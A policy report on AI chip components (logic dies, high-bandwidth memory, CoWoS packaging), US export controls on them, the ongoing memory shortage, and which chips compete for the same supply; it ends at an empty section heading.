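# Shared component limits in AI chip supply, and whether to control components or finished chips

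## The parts of an AI chip and where governments can control them

An AI chip is a processor for training or running artificial intelligence models, sold as a finished package of computing circuits and memory. Nvidia, an American company, is the best-known designer, and Google, Amazon and AMD also design chips. Their chips all depend on the same three inputs. Logic wafers are silicon discs on which factories make the computing circuits. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds data and feeds it quickly to those circuits. Advanced packaging joins the two. A handful of companies, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, supply these inputs.

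Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow China's progress in AI and its military uses. The restrictions began with finished chips and chipmaking machines, and later spread to memory and the renting of computing power. They also affect domestic buyers, because when memory is sold out, each unit that goes into a chip for China is one fewer for American data centres. Governments therefore have to choose where in the supply chain to intervene, and they need to know whether controlling components would achieve more than controlling finished chips, with fewer drawbacks. Achieving more can mean denying computing power to a rival or securing it for domestic buyers, and these two aims may require different rules. The drawbacks include lost sales, enforcement work and friction with the allied countries that make the components.

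### One chip from design to server

The Nvidia H200 is a convenient example because it is at the centre of a later dispute. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

Nvidia designs the H200 but does not manufacture it. Its annual report describes a strategy of hiring other companies for every stage of production (Nvidia, 2026). The first of these companies is a foundry, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs. For the H200, this is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry in the world. TSMC prints many copies of the design on a logic wafer and cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of circuitry. The H200 uses the same logic die as its predecessor, the H100, according to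 AI-HPC's technical guide *H200 Hardware Architecture*. TechPowerUp's hardware database entry *NVIDIA GH100* lists that die as having 80 billion transistors and an area of 814 square millimetres, about the size of a large postage stamp. The logic die does the arithmetic, which in AI work is mostly multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers.

The memory comes from a different industry. HBM is a form of DRAM, the standard short-term memory in computers, phones and servers. Ordinary DRAM chips sit side by side on a circuit board and exchange data with the processor through fairly narrow channels. The memory manufacturer Micron explains that HBM makers stack DRAM dies and run electrical connections vertically through the silicon. A finished stack usually has 8 or 12 DRAM dies on a base die that handles communication with the processor. The H200 has six stacks, which hold 141 gigabytes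 in total.

TSMC then joins logic and memory by a process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with thousands of fine wires. The market research firm Yole Group found this arrangement in the H100. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a study of chip inputs by the research group Epoch AI. CoWoS also turns the components into a finished chip. Before this step, a government can write separate rules for memory and logic because they are separate goods from separate factories.

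Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test Nvidia's final products. The H200 typically goes into a data centre server that holds four or eight of the chips.

### Why memory bandwidth limits AI work

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that a processor can read from its memory each second. Nvidia lists the H200's bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second. For much AI work, even that bandwidth is the main limit on the chip's speed.

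A language model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training has set. To write one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip has to move practically all of the weights from HBM to the logic die. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, the time is easy to work out:

- 70 billion weights × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes
- 140 gigabytes ÷ 4,800 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.029 seconds

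So each token takes at least 29 milliseconds, and one user can receive at most about 34 tokens a second, however fast the logic die is. The arithmetic for each token, one multiplication and one addition per weight, comes to 140 billion operations. Lenovo Press, which documents Lenovo's servers, puts the H200's peak at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the 29 milliseconds.

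Operators narrow this gap by serving many users in one batch, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. But each conversation also needs its own memory, and in this example the weights already fill 140 of the 141 gigabytes. To make room, the operator would have to store the weights in a more compact form or spread the model over several chips. Training uses each weight for many examples at once, so the speed of the logic die matters more there.

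The H200 and H100 use the same logic die, so comparing them isolates the effect of memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. In Nvidia's own test, the H200 ran the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Nvidia used a batch of 32 on the H200 and only 8 on the H100, which inflates the speedup, though one benefit of extra memory is that it allows larger batches.

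### How few companies make the parts

TSMC makes the logic wafers for the leading American designs and also does the CoWoS packaging. Almost all HBM comes from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron. Together they make 97 percent of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary that argues for tighter controls on memory. Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026) add in *High Bandwidth Memory*, a RAND Corporation primer, that the complex stages of production take place in a handful of East Asian facilities. Nvidia buys from all three memory makers, so it has some choice of supplier, but there is no fourth company of comparable scale.

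The machines that make the components come from equally few firms. These firms include ASML in the Netherlands, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon; Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States; and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

The inputs differ in how much of each goes to AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, and that they take roughly 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity. Their share of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025 was about 11 percent, because phones, personal computers and networking equipment need these wafers too. A rule on HBM therefore affects almost only AI chips, whereas a rule on advanced wafers has to separate AI processors from a much larger number of phone and computer chips. Memory also accounts for most of the four designers' component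 costs, with its share rising from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

### Four points of control

A government that wants to limit another country's AI computing power can restrict chipmaking machines, chip components, finished chips or the use of those chips. The United States now restricts all four through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls.

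**Machines.** Since 2022, BIS has required licences to sell China specified equipment for making advanced chips. It extended the rules to certain packaging tools in 2024.

**Components.** In December 2024 BIS began requiring a licence to export HBM stacks to China. A January 2025 rule requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic die is meant for a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

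**Finished chips.** A company needs a licence to send chips above a set level of computing performance to China and some other countries.

**Use of computing power.** Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China.

BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they may not import. Similar gaps exist all along the supply chain. A Chinese designer such as Huawei can get around a ban on finished chips by combining its own logic dies with imported HBM. If HBM stacks are banned, the same memory can still enter China inside a finished processor, because the control entry in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) excludes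 memory that shares a package with logic when the package's main function is processing. Controls on chipmaking equipment apply earlier in the supply chain, but they take effect slowly because factories can keep using the equipment they already own.

### How the rules measure chips and reach foreign factories

US rules classify finished chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

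TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. It is doubled because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. The H200's TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the threshold of 4,800 in BIS's 2025 text. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure relies on sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros, which the rule does not count.

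A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the logic die. The H200 has a density of about 19.5. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more, so a designer cannot avoid the rule by making smaller chips and selling more of them. The rule on data centres also uses TPP, with a combined limit of 12,000,000, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, or 95 servers of eight.

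TPP does not account for memory. The H100 and the H200 have the same logic die, so their TPP is practically the same even though they can run a large model at different speeds.

Most of these goods never pass through the United States, and BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, jurisdiction depends on how the item was made and on where, or to whom, it is going. An item made abroad can fall under US law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is itself a product of such technology. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea use American tools and software, so this condition is easy to meet. A sale under US jurisdiction does not always need a licence; the exporter has to check that separately, based on the item,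 the destination and the buyer.

The rule has several versions, and the one for advanced computing covers AI chips. Morrison Foerster consider it a major development that BIS kept this version's worldwide reach in November 2026 while repealing most of a broader licensing scheme from January 2025. A Chinese company cannot avoid the licence requirement by buying in a third country, because the requirement also applies to any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May 2026 guidance. But much depends on what the exporter knows about the final user, which leaves room for front companies.

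Some restrictions depend on who the buyer is, regardless of how well the goods perform. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods. In 2020 BIS combined the list with the foreign direct product rule, so that any company in the world using American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei came under US control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), one weakness is that the list covers only the parts of a company it names. Huawei sold its Honor business in November 2020, BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed organisations. Miller & Chevalier's law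 firm review *BIS Export Controls* calls this change the Affiliates Rule. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, during trade talks with China.

### The finished-chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022, when BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced restrictions on China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that fell outside the rule because it had cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later BIS rewrote the thresholds in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the new tests of TPP and performance density covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with fewer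 computing cores but advanced HBM, which made it well suited to running models. BIS required a licence for the H20 in 2025 and granted one within months. Since January 2026 BIS has considered licence applications for the H200 case by case, on conditions that include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

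The H20 is the clearest early example of why it is useful to look at components. Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic performance to comply with a limit, but it could still offer Chinese customers a useful product because the limit did not cover memory.

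## Why high-bandwidth memory is in short supply

Micron finished allocating all its 2026 HBM output in the last quarter of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that SK Hynix, the leading HBM producer, reportedly sold all its 2026 output and stopped taking new orders for its major memory products.

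Buyers want more AI chips, and each new generation of chip also carries more memory. According to CSIS, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are projected to spend roughly $650 billion on data centres in 2026, three times the $217 billion they spent in 2024. The memory on Nvidia's largest chips has grown from 80 gigabytes on the A100 to a planned 1,024 gigabytes on the Rubin Ultra, according to Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They observe that when a new chip offers more memory, developers soon build larger models to fill it.

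Growing demand for memory has mostly raised prices rather than output. Micron's revenue in the quarter to early September 2026 was almost five times that of a year earlier, and Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) attributes the company's gross margin of 87 percent to rising memory prices. The supply of HBM is inelastic, meaning that output barely rises as prices climb, partly for technical reasons and partly because of the history of the memory business.

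### From silicon wafer to approved stack

An HBM stack starts in a DRAM factory. Micron makes three kinds of wafer for it. The first provides the DRAM dies for most of the layers, which have electrical connections running through the silicon. The second provides the top DRAM die, which is thicker and needs no such connections because nothing sits above it. The third provides the base die. Output at this step depends on how many wafers the factory can process, which depends on its cleanroom space, the dust-free floor area where the machines stand. Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, named cleanroom space as the main constraint on supply when an analyst asked why the company was not spending more, according to the financial news site Barchart.

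The vertical connections are called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The factory etches tiny holes into the wafer, fills them with metal, fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds away the back until the metal shows. Ordinary DRAM does not need these steps. Patel and colleagues identify the tools for these steps as the main bottleneck in converting a DRAM line to HBM, and the industry now measures HBM capacity by TSV capacity. TSVs must also carry power to the top of the stack. In HBM3E, the generation that the H200 uses, SK Hynix fitted almost six times as many TSVs as before, which cut the voltage lost on one of the power supply lines by up to 75 percent.

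Grinding also makes the dies thin enough to stack. The industry standard long limited stack height to 720 micrometres. A stack of 12 DRAM dies and a base die therefore had about 55 micrometres for each layer, including the gaps, or roughly half the thickness of office paper. Dies this thin warp and break easily, which lowers output. The standards body JEDEC has since raised the limit to 775 micrometres, enough for 16 layers. Raising it further would be difficult, because the stack has to be level with the logic die beside it and a standard wafer is 775 micrometres thick.

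Bonding machines then join the layers, whose connections are only about 40 micrometres apart. Samsung and Micron press and heat the joints one layer at a time. SK Hynix forms them in a batch, which Patel and colleagues consider far more productive. With either method, bonding capacity limits how many stacks a factory can finish, and few companies make the machines. Until late 2024, the South Korean firm Hanmi was SK Hynix's only supplier of one essential type of bonder. SK Hynix then placed a large order with a rival, Hanwha, and in April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that within months, if not weeks, SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its most important products without the engineers, and that Samsung and Micron could not have quickly made up the loss. The engineers returned after SK Hynix placed a small order with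 Hanmi.

The base die needs a logic manufacturing process, so a memory maker has to secure a separate supply of these dies or make them itself. According to the transcript *MU Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, Micron makes its own for HBM4, the generation that entered volume production in 2026. HBM4 base dies can also be designed for a particular customer, and Patel and colleagues list OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD among the companies working on custom HBM. A maker could not easily sell a stack built for one customer to another, so customisation would make a tight market less flexible.

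Makers test dies before stacking them, then test the complete stack. A stack can have sound connections and still fail because it runs too hot or too slowly. Faults found after these tests are expensive because the stack may already share a package with a costly logic die. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are the leading cause of failures in data-centre GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells.

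The chip designer has to approve, or qualify, the memory before volume sales begin. In June 2025 Micron was still taking HBM4 through qualification, according to *MU (2025 - Q3)*, a summary of its earnings call by the data service dafinchi.ai. S&P Global dates the first HBM4 shipments for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform to March 2026. Part of that nine-month gap may reflect Nvidia's schedule, but a new production line adds nothing to the supply of AI chips until a customer approves its output. The machines used to make the memory can also need approval. When SK Hynix placed its order, Hanwha's bonders had not qualified for making Nvidia's memory.

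Because a stack needs every one of these steps, the scarcest input sets the limit. For a 12-layer product, the number of stacks a maker can assemble in a month is the smallest of:

- good DRAM dies ÷ 12
- good base dies
- the number of stacks that the bonding and testing lines can process

Spending on any other step does not raise output until the maker also expands the scarcest one.

### How stacking multiplies losses

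Yield is the share of production that works. Suppose a maker successfully adds each layer with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the whole stack. If the layers fail independently, the yield of a stack with *n* DRAM layers is

yield = *p*ⁿ

A good stack then uses up, on average, *n* ÷ *p*ⁿ DRAM dies, counting those lost in failed stacks.

| DRAM layers | Yield at 99% per layer | Yield at 98% per layer | Dies used per good stack at 99% | Dies used per good stack at 98% |
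|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 88.6% | 78.5% | 13.5 | 15.3 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 72.4% | 18.8 | 22.1 |

If the yield per layer falls from 99 to 98 percent, the yield of a 16-layer stack falls by almost 13 percentage points. Taller stacks also use more dies for the same amount of memory. At 98 percent yield per layer, a 16-layer stack holds twice as much as an 8-layer stack, but making a working one takes 2.35 times as many dies.

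Real stacks depart from this formula partly because small flaws add up. Patel and colleagues explain that a slight tilt, acceptable in each of a few layers, can become unacceptable higher up, so *p* falls as the stack grows. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but in SK Hynix's batch method, one bad heating step can damage many joints at once.

The formula also starts with good dies, and Patel and colleagues think the wafer stage is a bigger problem than stacking. If, for illustration, only 70 percent of DRAM dies passed their tests, the 13.5 good dies in the table would require about 19 dies on the wafer. The makers do not publish their yields. According to Patel and colleagues, all three had much lower yields on HBM than on ordinary memory in 2025, and Samsung's were the worst. Samsung's losses raised prices across the industry because the wafers it wasted could have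 become ordinary DRAM.

### What HBM costs in ordinary memory

HBM needs more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM, and Micron calls the ratio between the two the trade ratio. For HBM3E the ratio is three to one, according to investors' notes on a Micron call (*Q2-25 FY24 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, Motley Fool forum). Micron expects it to be more than three for HBM4, moving towards four, according to the dafinchi.ai summary. S&P Global similarly reported in June 2026 that HBM takes more than three times the wafer capacity per bit and that the ratio rises with each generation.

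A 12-layer stack of either generation holds 36 gigabytes. The same wafer area would have produced 108 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM at a ratio of three to one, or 144 at four to one. At three to one, the H200's 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory displace about 423 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 26 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

Much of the difference comes from HBM's larger dies, which need room for vertical connections. Patel and colleagues compare two SK Hynix products and find that ordinary DDR4 memory stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, 1.85 times as much as HBM3's 0.16. Reaching Micron's ratio of three would require another factor of about 1.6, most likely from lower yield. The comparison is rough because Micron's ratio refers to its own, newer products.

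The effect on a whole factory is easier to see with round numbers. Take a plant that processes 100 wafers, each good for one unit of ordinary DRAM or a third of a unit of HBM:

- With 10 wafers for HBM, it makes 90 units of ordinary DRAM and 3.3 units of HBM.
- With 30 wafers for HBM, it makes 70 units of ordinary DRAM and 10 units of HBM.

HBM output triples, ordinary DRAM output falls by 22 percent, and total output falls by 14 percent. If the ratio then rises to four, the plant needs 40 wafers to make the same 10 units of HBM, leaving only 60 for ordinary DRAM. A boom in AI chips can therefore cause a shortage of memory for phones, cars and personal computers. Makers have tried to ease the shortage by converting some cleanroom space from flash storage to DRAM, but this spreads the shortage to flash, as Micron acknowledged in a June 2026 call transcribed by the brokerage platform moomoo.

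The three-to-one trade between ordinary DRAM and HBM also sets a minimum price for HBM. To earn as much from a wafer of HBM as from a wafer of ordinary DRAM, a maker must charge at least three times as much per bit, plus the cost of stacking. Patel and colleagues judged that 2025 prices made HBM the more profitable product for SK Hynix and Micron. The shortage of ordinary DRAM has since changed this. *Micron Earnings Call* (Bao, 2026), a Chinese-language report, reports that Micron said on its 30 September 2026 call that large price increases for its 2027 HBM would narrow the gap in gross margin between HBM and ordinary DRAM. This implies that HBM had become the less profitable of the two. AI chip designers now have to outbid other memory buyers even to keep the current number of wafers in HBM production.

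### Why the makers did not build sooner

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all HBM and also dominate ordinary memory. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* puts their combined share of global memory supply at 95 percent. Samsung is the largest memory maker overall, while SK Hynix is Nvidia's main supplier of HBM. Micron entered the HBM market late, skipping one generation, and expected its share of HBM to match its share of DRAM by the second half of 2025.

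All three had recently been through a slump. In the first quarter of 2023, the industry had 31 weeks' supply of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' market newsletter *DRAM Super-Cycle?*. The memory market has long had such swings because makers commit to new plants when prices are high, and the plants open years later, often at the same time as their competitors'. Ordinary DRAM also differs little between makers, so they compete mainly on price when there is too much of it.

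CSIS estimates that a new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start production. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, says construction and equipment take at least two years and describes an industry still afraid of another collapse. Smaller expansions are slow too. In the abstract of a talk for the industry association SEMI, TechInsights analyst Mike Howard lists long waits for new machines and the conversion of existing lines among the reasons supply takes several years to respond. Much of the capacity missing in 2026 would therefore have required decisions in 2023 or 2024, when the industry had too much memory or had only just worked through its surplus.

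There is also evidence that the makers have held back by choice. The market research firm IDC (2026) attributes part of the shortage to "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that the main producers put profit and advanced products ahead of volume. The investors' notes on Micron's earlier call record the company urging other flash makers to cut capacity and investment, although flash was then in surplus. SK Hynix's finances in October 2026 fit the same explanation. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company planned to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity that year, less than half of its third-quarter operating profit, and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders. Much of the money for shareholders came from one-off investment gains, but a lack of cash clearly did not limit construction.

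Memory makers' fear of a glut is hard to separate from physical limits, because a company with no free cleanroom space cannot usefully buy more machines. Micron's budget suggests that both have mattered. Micron raised its planned investment for fiscal 2026 to about $20 billion, according to MarketBeat (2025). It plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, and most of the increase will pay for buildings. Its finance chief told investors that long-term contracts had made demand certain enough to start new sites early. That is consistent with fear of a glut having held back construction, but the new buildings cannot add supply for a year or more.

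### Contracts that move the risk to buyers

Memory makers now ask their customers to carry much of the risk of expansion. By the end of September 2026, Micron had signed 26 long-term agreements worth about $150 billion in future sales. These are take-or-pay contracts, so customers must pay for the agreed quantity even if they no longer want it. Customers had backed the agreements with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. Some agreements run until 2031.

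Other suppliers are asking for similar terms. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report of suppliers that demand 25 to 30 percent of the purchase price in advance and sometimes ask customers to share the cost of a factory. A company such as Nvidia can secure memory years ahead by paying in advance, while a smaller buyer without the cash has to compete for a shrinking remainder.

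These contracts encourage construction, but they make supply less flexible during construction. A memory maker that has promised its 2027 output cannot easily redirect it to a new customer, even one a government wants to favour. A government that intervened during that time would have to work through the companies that hold the contracts or override the contracts.

### Sold-out capacity and new factories

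SK Hynix made the most far-reaching claim when it said on its October 2026 earnings call that it had effectively sold out of DRAM and HBM through 2029. Faisal and Schoon (2026), in *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*, both reported this. But in its presentation the same day, the company said that long-term agreements covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Both statements can be true if total capacity includes flash storage, or if SK Hynix counts expected orders that are not yet in long-term contracts. The contracted share is the firmer measure of what customers have to buy.

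Micron has commitments for more than 75 percent of its 2027 output and is now negotiating mainly over 2028. Samsung has sold its HBM for 2027, according to Faisal, and wants contracts for 60 to 70 percent of its capacity by 2030. As early as August, industry sources cited in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) said that manufacturers had completed much of their allocation for 2027.

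The new plants will open in stages. Micron expects its HBM assembly and test plant in Singapore to contribute to supply from 2027, and it has brought forward the first wafers from its new Idaho factory to the middle of that year (*Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). SK Hynix is building a cluster of factories at Yongin in South Korea that could add to supply from 2028, but it may have only a sixth of its planned new capacity by then (Saleem, *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*, 2026). Saleem adds that other South Korean factories planned by Samsung and SK Hynix will need a decade of continuous work to reach full operation.

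Samsung's largest recent HBM project is a set of five packaging lines at Onyang, which will cost 46 trillion won (about $34 billion) and are planned to open in June 2028. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, points out that these lines will stack dies from other factories. They will not produce any DRAM themselves, so they will stand partly idle if DRAM wafers are still the scarcest input in 2028. Equipment accounts for 40 trillion won of the budget and buildings for 6 trillion, which indicates how much machinery stacking now requires.

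### Forecasts for 2027, 2028 and 2030

The length of the shortage matters for export policy because chips for China stop competing for memory with American orders once memory makers have spare capacity.

The most optimistic forecast comes from Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing. It expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity grows and demand shifts (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). By contrast, the chief executive of the supplier SK Hynix, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted in July that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Micron, another supplier, also expects its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years to be tighter than 2026.

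Several forecasters expect the shortage to last until about 2028. Intel's chief executive said early in 2026 that he saw no relief before then. Hwang (2026), in the Counterpoint Research report *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, calls 2028 the likely turning point because new factories will begin to raise output. SK Hynix expects the shortage to continue through 2030. Micron has given no date, and its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in September that he could not see when supply and demand would balance, even with the new cleanrooms the industry had planned.

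Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because those customers are more willing to sign expensive contracts. The suppliers' case for 2027 is still stronger than Sigmaintell's, because they have already committed most of that year's output and few of the new plants will be running. Forecasts for later years depend mainly on AI spending. Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, according to Faisal, which is about 22 percent a year. The chairman of SK Hynix's parent group expects total demand for memory to rise by 50 to 60 percent in 2027 alone, according to 3DM's *AI吃掉全部产能！三星、海力士、美光2027年内存已提前卖光* (2026), a Chinese news item. If he is right, demand will far outgrow supply in 2027, and 2028 will begin with a larger shortage than 2026 did. If demand grows by less than about 22 percent a year, new capacity will start to catch up. These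 percentages are only a guide, since better manufacturing increases the number of bits on a wafer and a shift towards HBM reduces it.

### Could the shortage end in a glut?

Castellano expects the capacity that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are adding to arrive in 2028 and 2029, just as growth in HBM slows, which would repeat the industry's usual mistake. Sigmaintell's forecast also includes a possible pullback in 2029, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a CSIS study (Howell, 2026), lists future overcapacity among the risks. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that a rally in memory shares had stalled over fears of oversupply. SK Hynix shares lost just over half their value between the middle of the year and late October, despite record profits. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion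 short of earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut infrastructure spending.

Orders may also exaggerate demand. 3DM reports that most customers received 60 to 70 percent of the memory they requested for 2027. A buyer that needs 100 units and expects to receive 65 percent of its order has a reason to order 154. CIGI describes hoarding by businesses ranging from street traders to major manufacturers. These excess orders disappear once buyers trust that memory will be available, so a small improvement in supply can lead to a large fall in orders.

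Another TechInsights newsletter, *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market*, gives a reason to expect a milder cycle, which is that most HBM is not a commodity. Makers build it for particular customers who have approved it, so they are less likely to produce large amounts without a buyer. Take-or-pay contracts also help, but they cover only part of the business. Micron expects its agreements to provide at least 35 percent of revenue up to 2030, and perhaps as much as half, which leaves the rest exposed to market prices. Contracts can also fail. Suppliers have withdrawn from agreements with the computer maker Framework during the present shortage, according to Faisal. In a glut, buyers would want to withdraw instead.

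The trade ratio would make a fall in HBM demand worse for the rest of the memory market. Suppose the maker in the 100-wafer example moves 20 wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM. It gives up 6.7 units of HBM and gains 20 units of ordinary DRAM, raising its ordinary DRAM output by 29 percent without building anything.

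## Which chips compete for the same memory, packaging and wafers

An export order takes a chip away from a domestic buyer only if both orders draw on the same scarce supply. The leading AI chips share much of their supply, but not all of it. In the table below, the B200 and B300 belong to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's, and Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Google designs the TPU v7 and Amazon designs Trainium3, mainly for their own data centres. An "8-high" stack contains eight DRAM dies.

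| Chip | Designer | Memory | Packaging | TSMC process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Nvidia | 6 stacks of HBM3E, 8-high | CoWoS-S | 4N (5 nm family) |
| B200 | Nvidia | 8 stacks of HBM3E, 8-high | CoWoS-L | 4NP (5 nm family) |
| B300 | Nvidia | 8 stacks of HBM3E, 12-high | CoWoS-L | 4NP (5 nm family) |
| Rubin | Nvidia | 8 stacks of HBM4, 12-high | CoWoS-L | 3 nm family |
| MI325X | AMD | 8 stacks of HBM3E, height uncertain | CoWoS-S | N5 (5 nm family) |
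| MI355X | AMD | 8 stacks of HBM3E, 12-high | CoWoS-S | 3 nm family |
| TPU v7 | Google | 8 stacks of HBM3E, 8-high | CoWoS-S | 3 nm family |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | 4 stacks of HBM3E, 12-high | CoWoS, version uncertain | 3 nm family |

The process names refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and the 3-nanometre family is the newer of the two. CoWoS-S joins the dies on a single silicon interposer, while CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges set in an organic layer. Some of the stack counts follow from memory capacity. An 8-high stack of HBM3E holds 24 gigabytes and a 12-high stack holds 36, so the B300's 288 gigabytes require eight 12-high stacks.

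The entries for the MI325X and Trainium3 are uncertain. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), lists the MI325X as using 8-high memory stacks. Eight such stacks would hold only 192 gigabytes, but AMD advertises 256, so the stacks are probably taller. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists Amazon's Trainium chips as using CoWoS-S packaging, but the IFP study leaves Trainium3 out of its list of CoWoS-S chips.

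### Sharing a part or sharing a factory

Unit rivalry means that two chips need the identical part. The H200 and B200 both use 8-high HBM3E stacks, so 24 stacks can supply four H200s or three B200s. Nvidia buys the stacks and designs both chips, so it can move stacks from one chip to the other without asking a memory maker to change anything. Google's TPU v7 uses the same type of stack, but Google loses supply only if a memory maker sells more to Nvidia and less for Google's chips.

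Capacity rivalry means that two chips need different parts made largely on the same equipment. IFP sets the threshold at roughly 70 percent shared equipment. Rubin needs HBM4, so it cannot use the H200's HBM3E memory. But SK Hynix and Micron, which have close to 80 percent of the HBM market, use the same DRAM process for both generations, so each wafer they process for HBM3E is one fewer for HBM4. Samsung makes its HBM4 dies on a newer process, so the two generations compete less directly for its wafers, though they still need similar equipment for vertical connections and stacking.

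The trade ratio from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how many Rubins could be supplied with the memory wafers used for H200s. The H200's six stacks hold 144 gigabytes, of which 141 are usable, and Rubin's eight stacks hold 288. If both generations needed the same wafer area per gigabyte, the memory for 100 H200s would use as much wafer area as the memory for 50 Rubins. If Rubin's HBM4 has a trade ratio of four to one and the H200's HBM3E three to one, the figure falls to about 38 Rubins.

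Chips also compete for logic wafers. According to IFP, TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre families share 85 to 90 percent of their tools. TSMC can switch a line from H200 to Blackwell dies by adjusting settings such as temperature and pressure. Rubin dies need the 3-nanometre process, but TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make them. A long production run of H200s could delay this conversion and so reduce the supply of Rubins.

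Competition for packaging is weaker than the table suggests. IFP treats the H200, MI355X and TPU v7 as competing unit for unit because all three use CoWoS-S. But each chip has its own interposer, so they share a production line rather than an identical part. Companies other than TSMC can also do this packaging. Nvidia used the American company Amkor to package H200s bound for China, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report. Those chips put less pressure on TSMC's packaging lines but still needed memory and logic wafers.

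### Why capacity moves more slowly than parts

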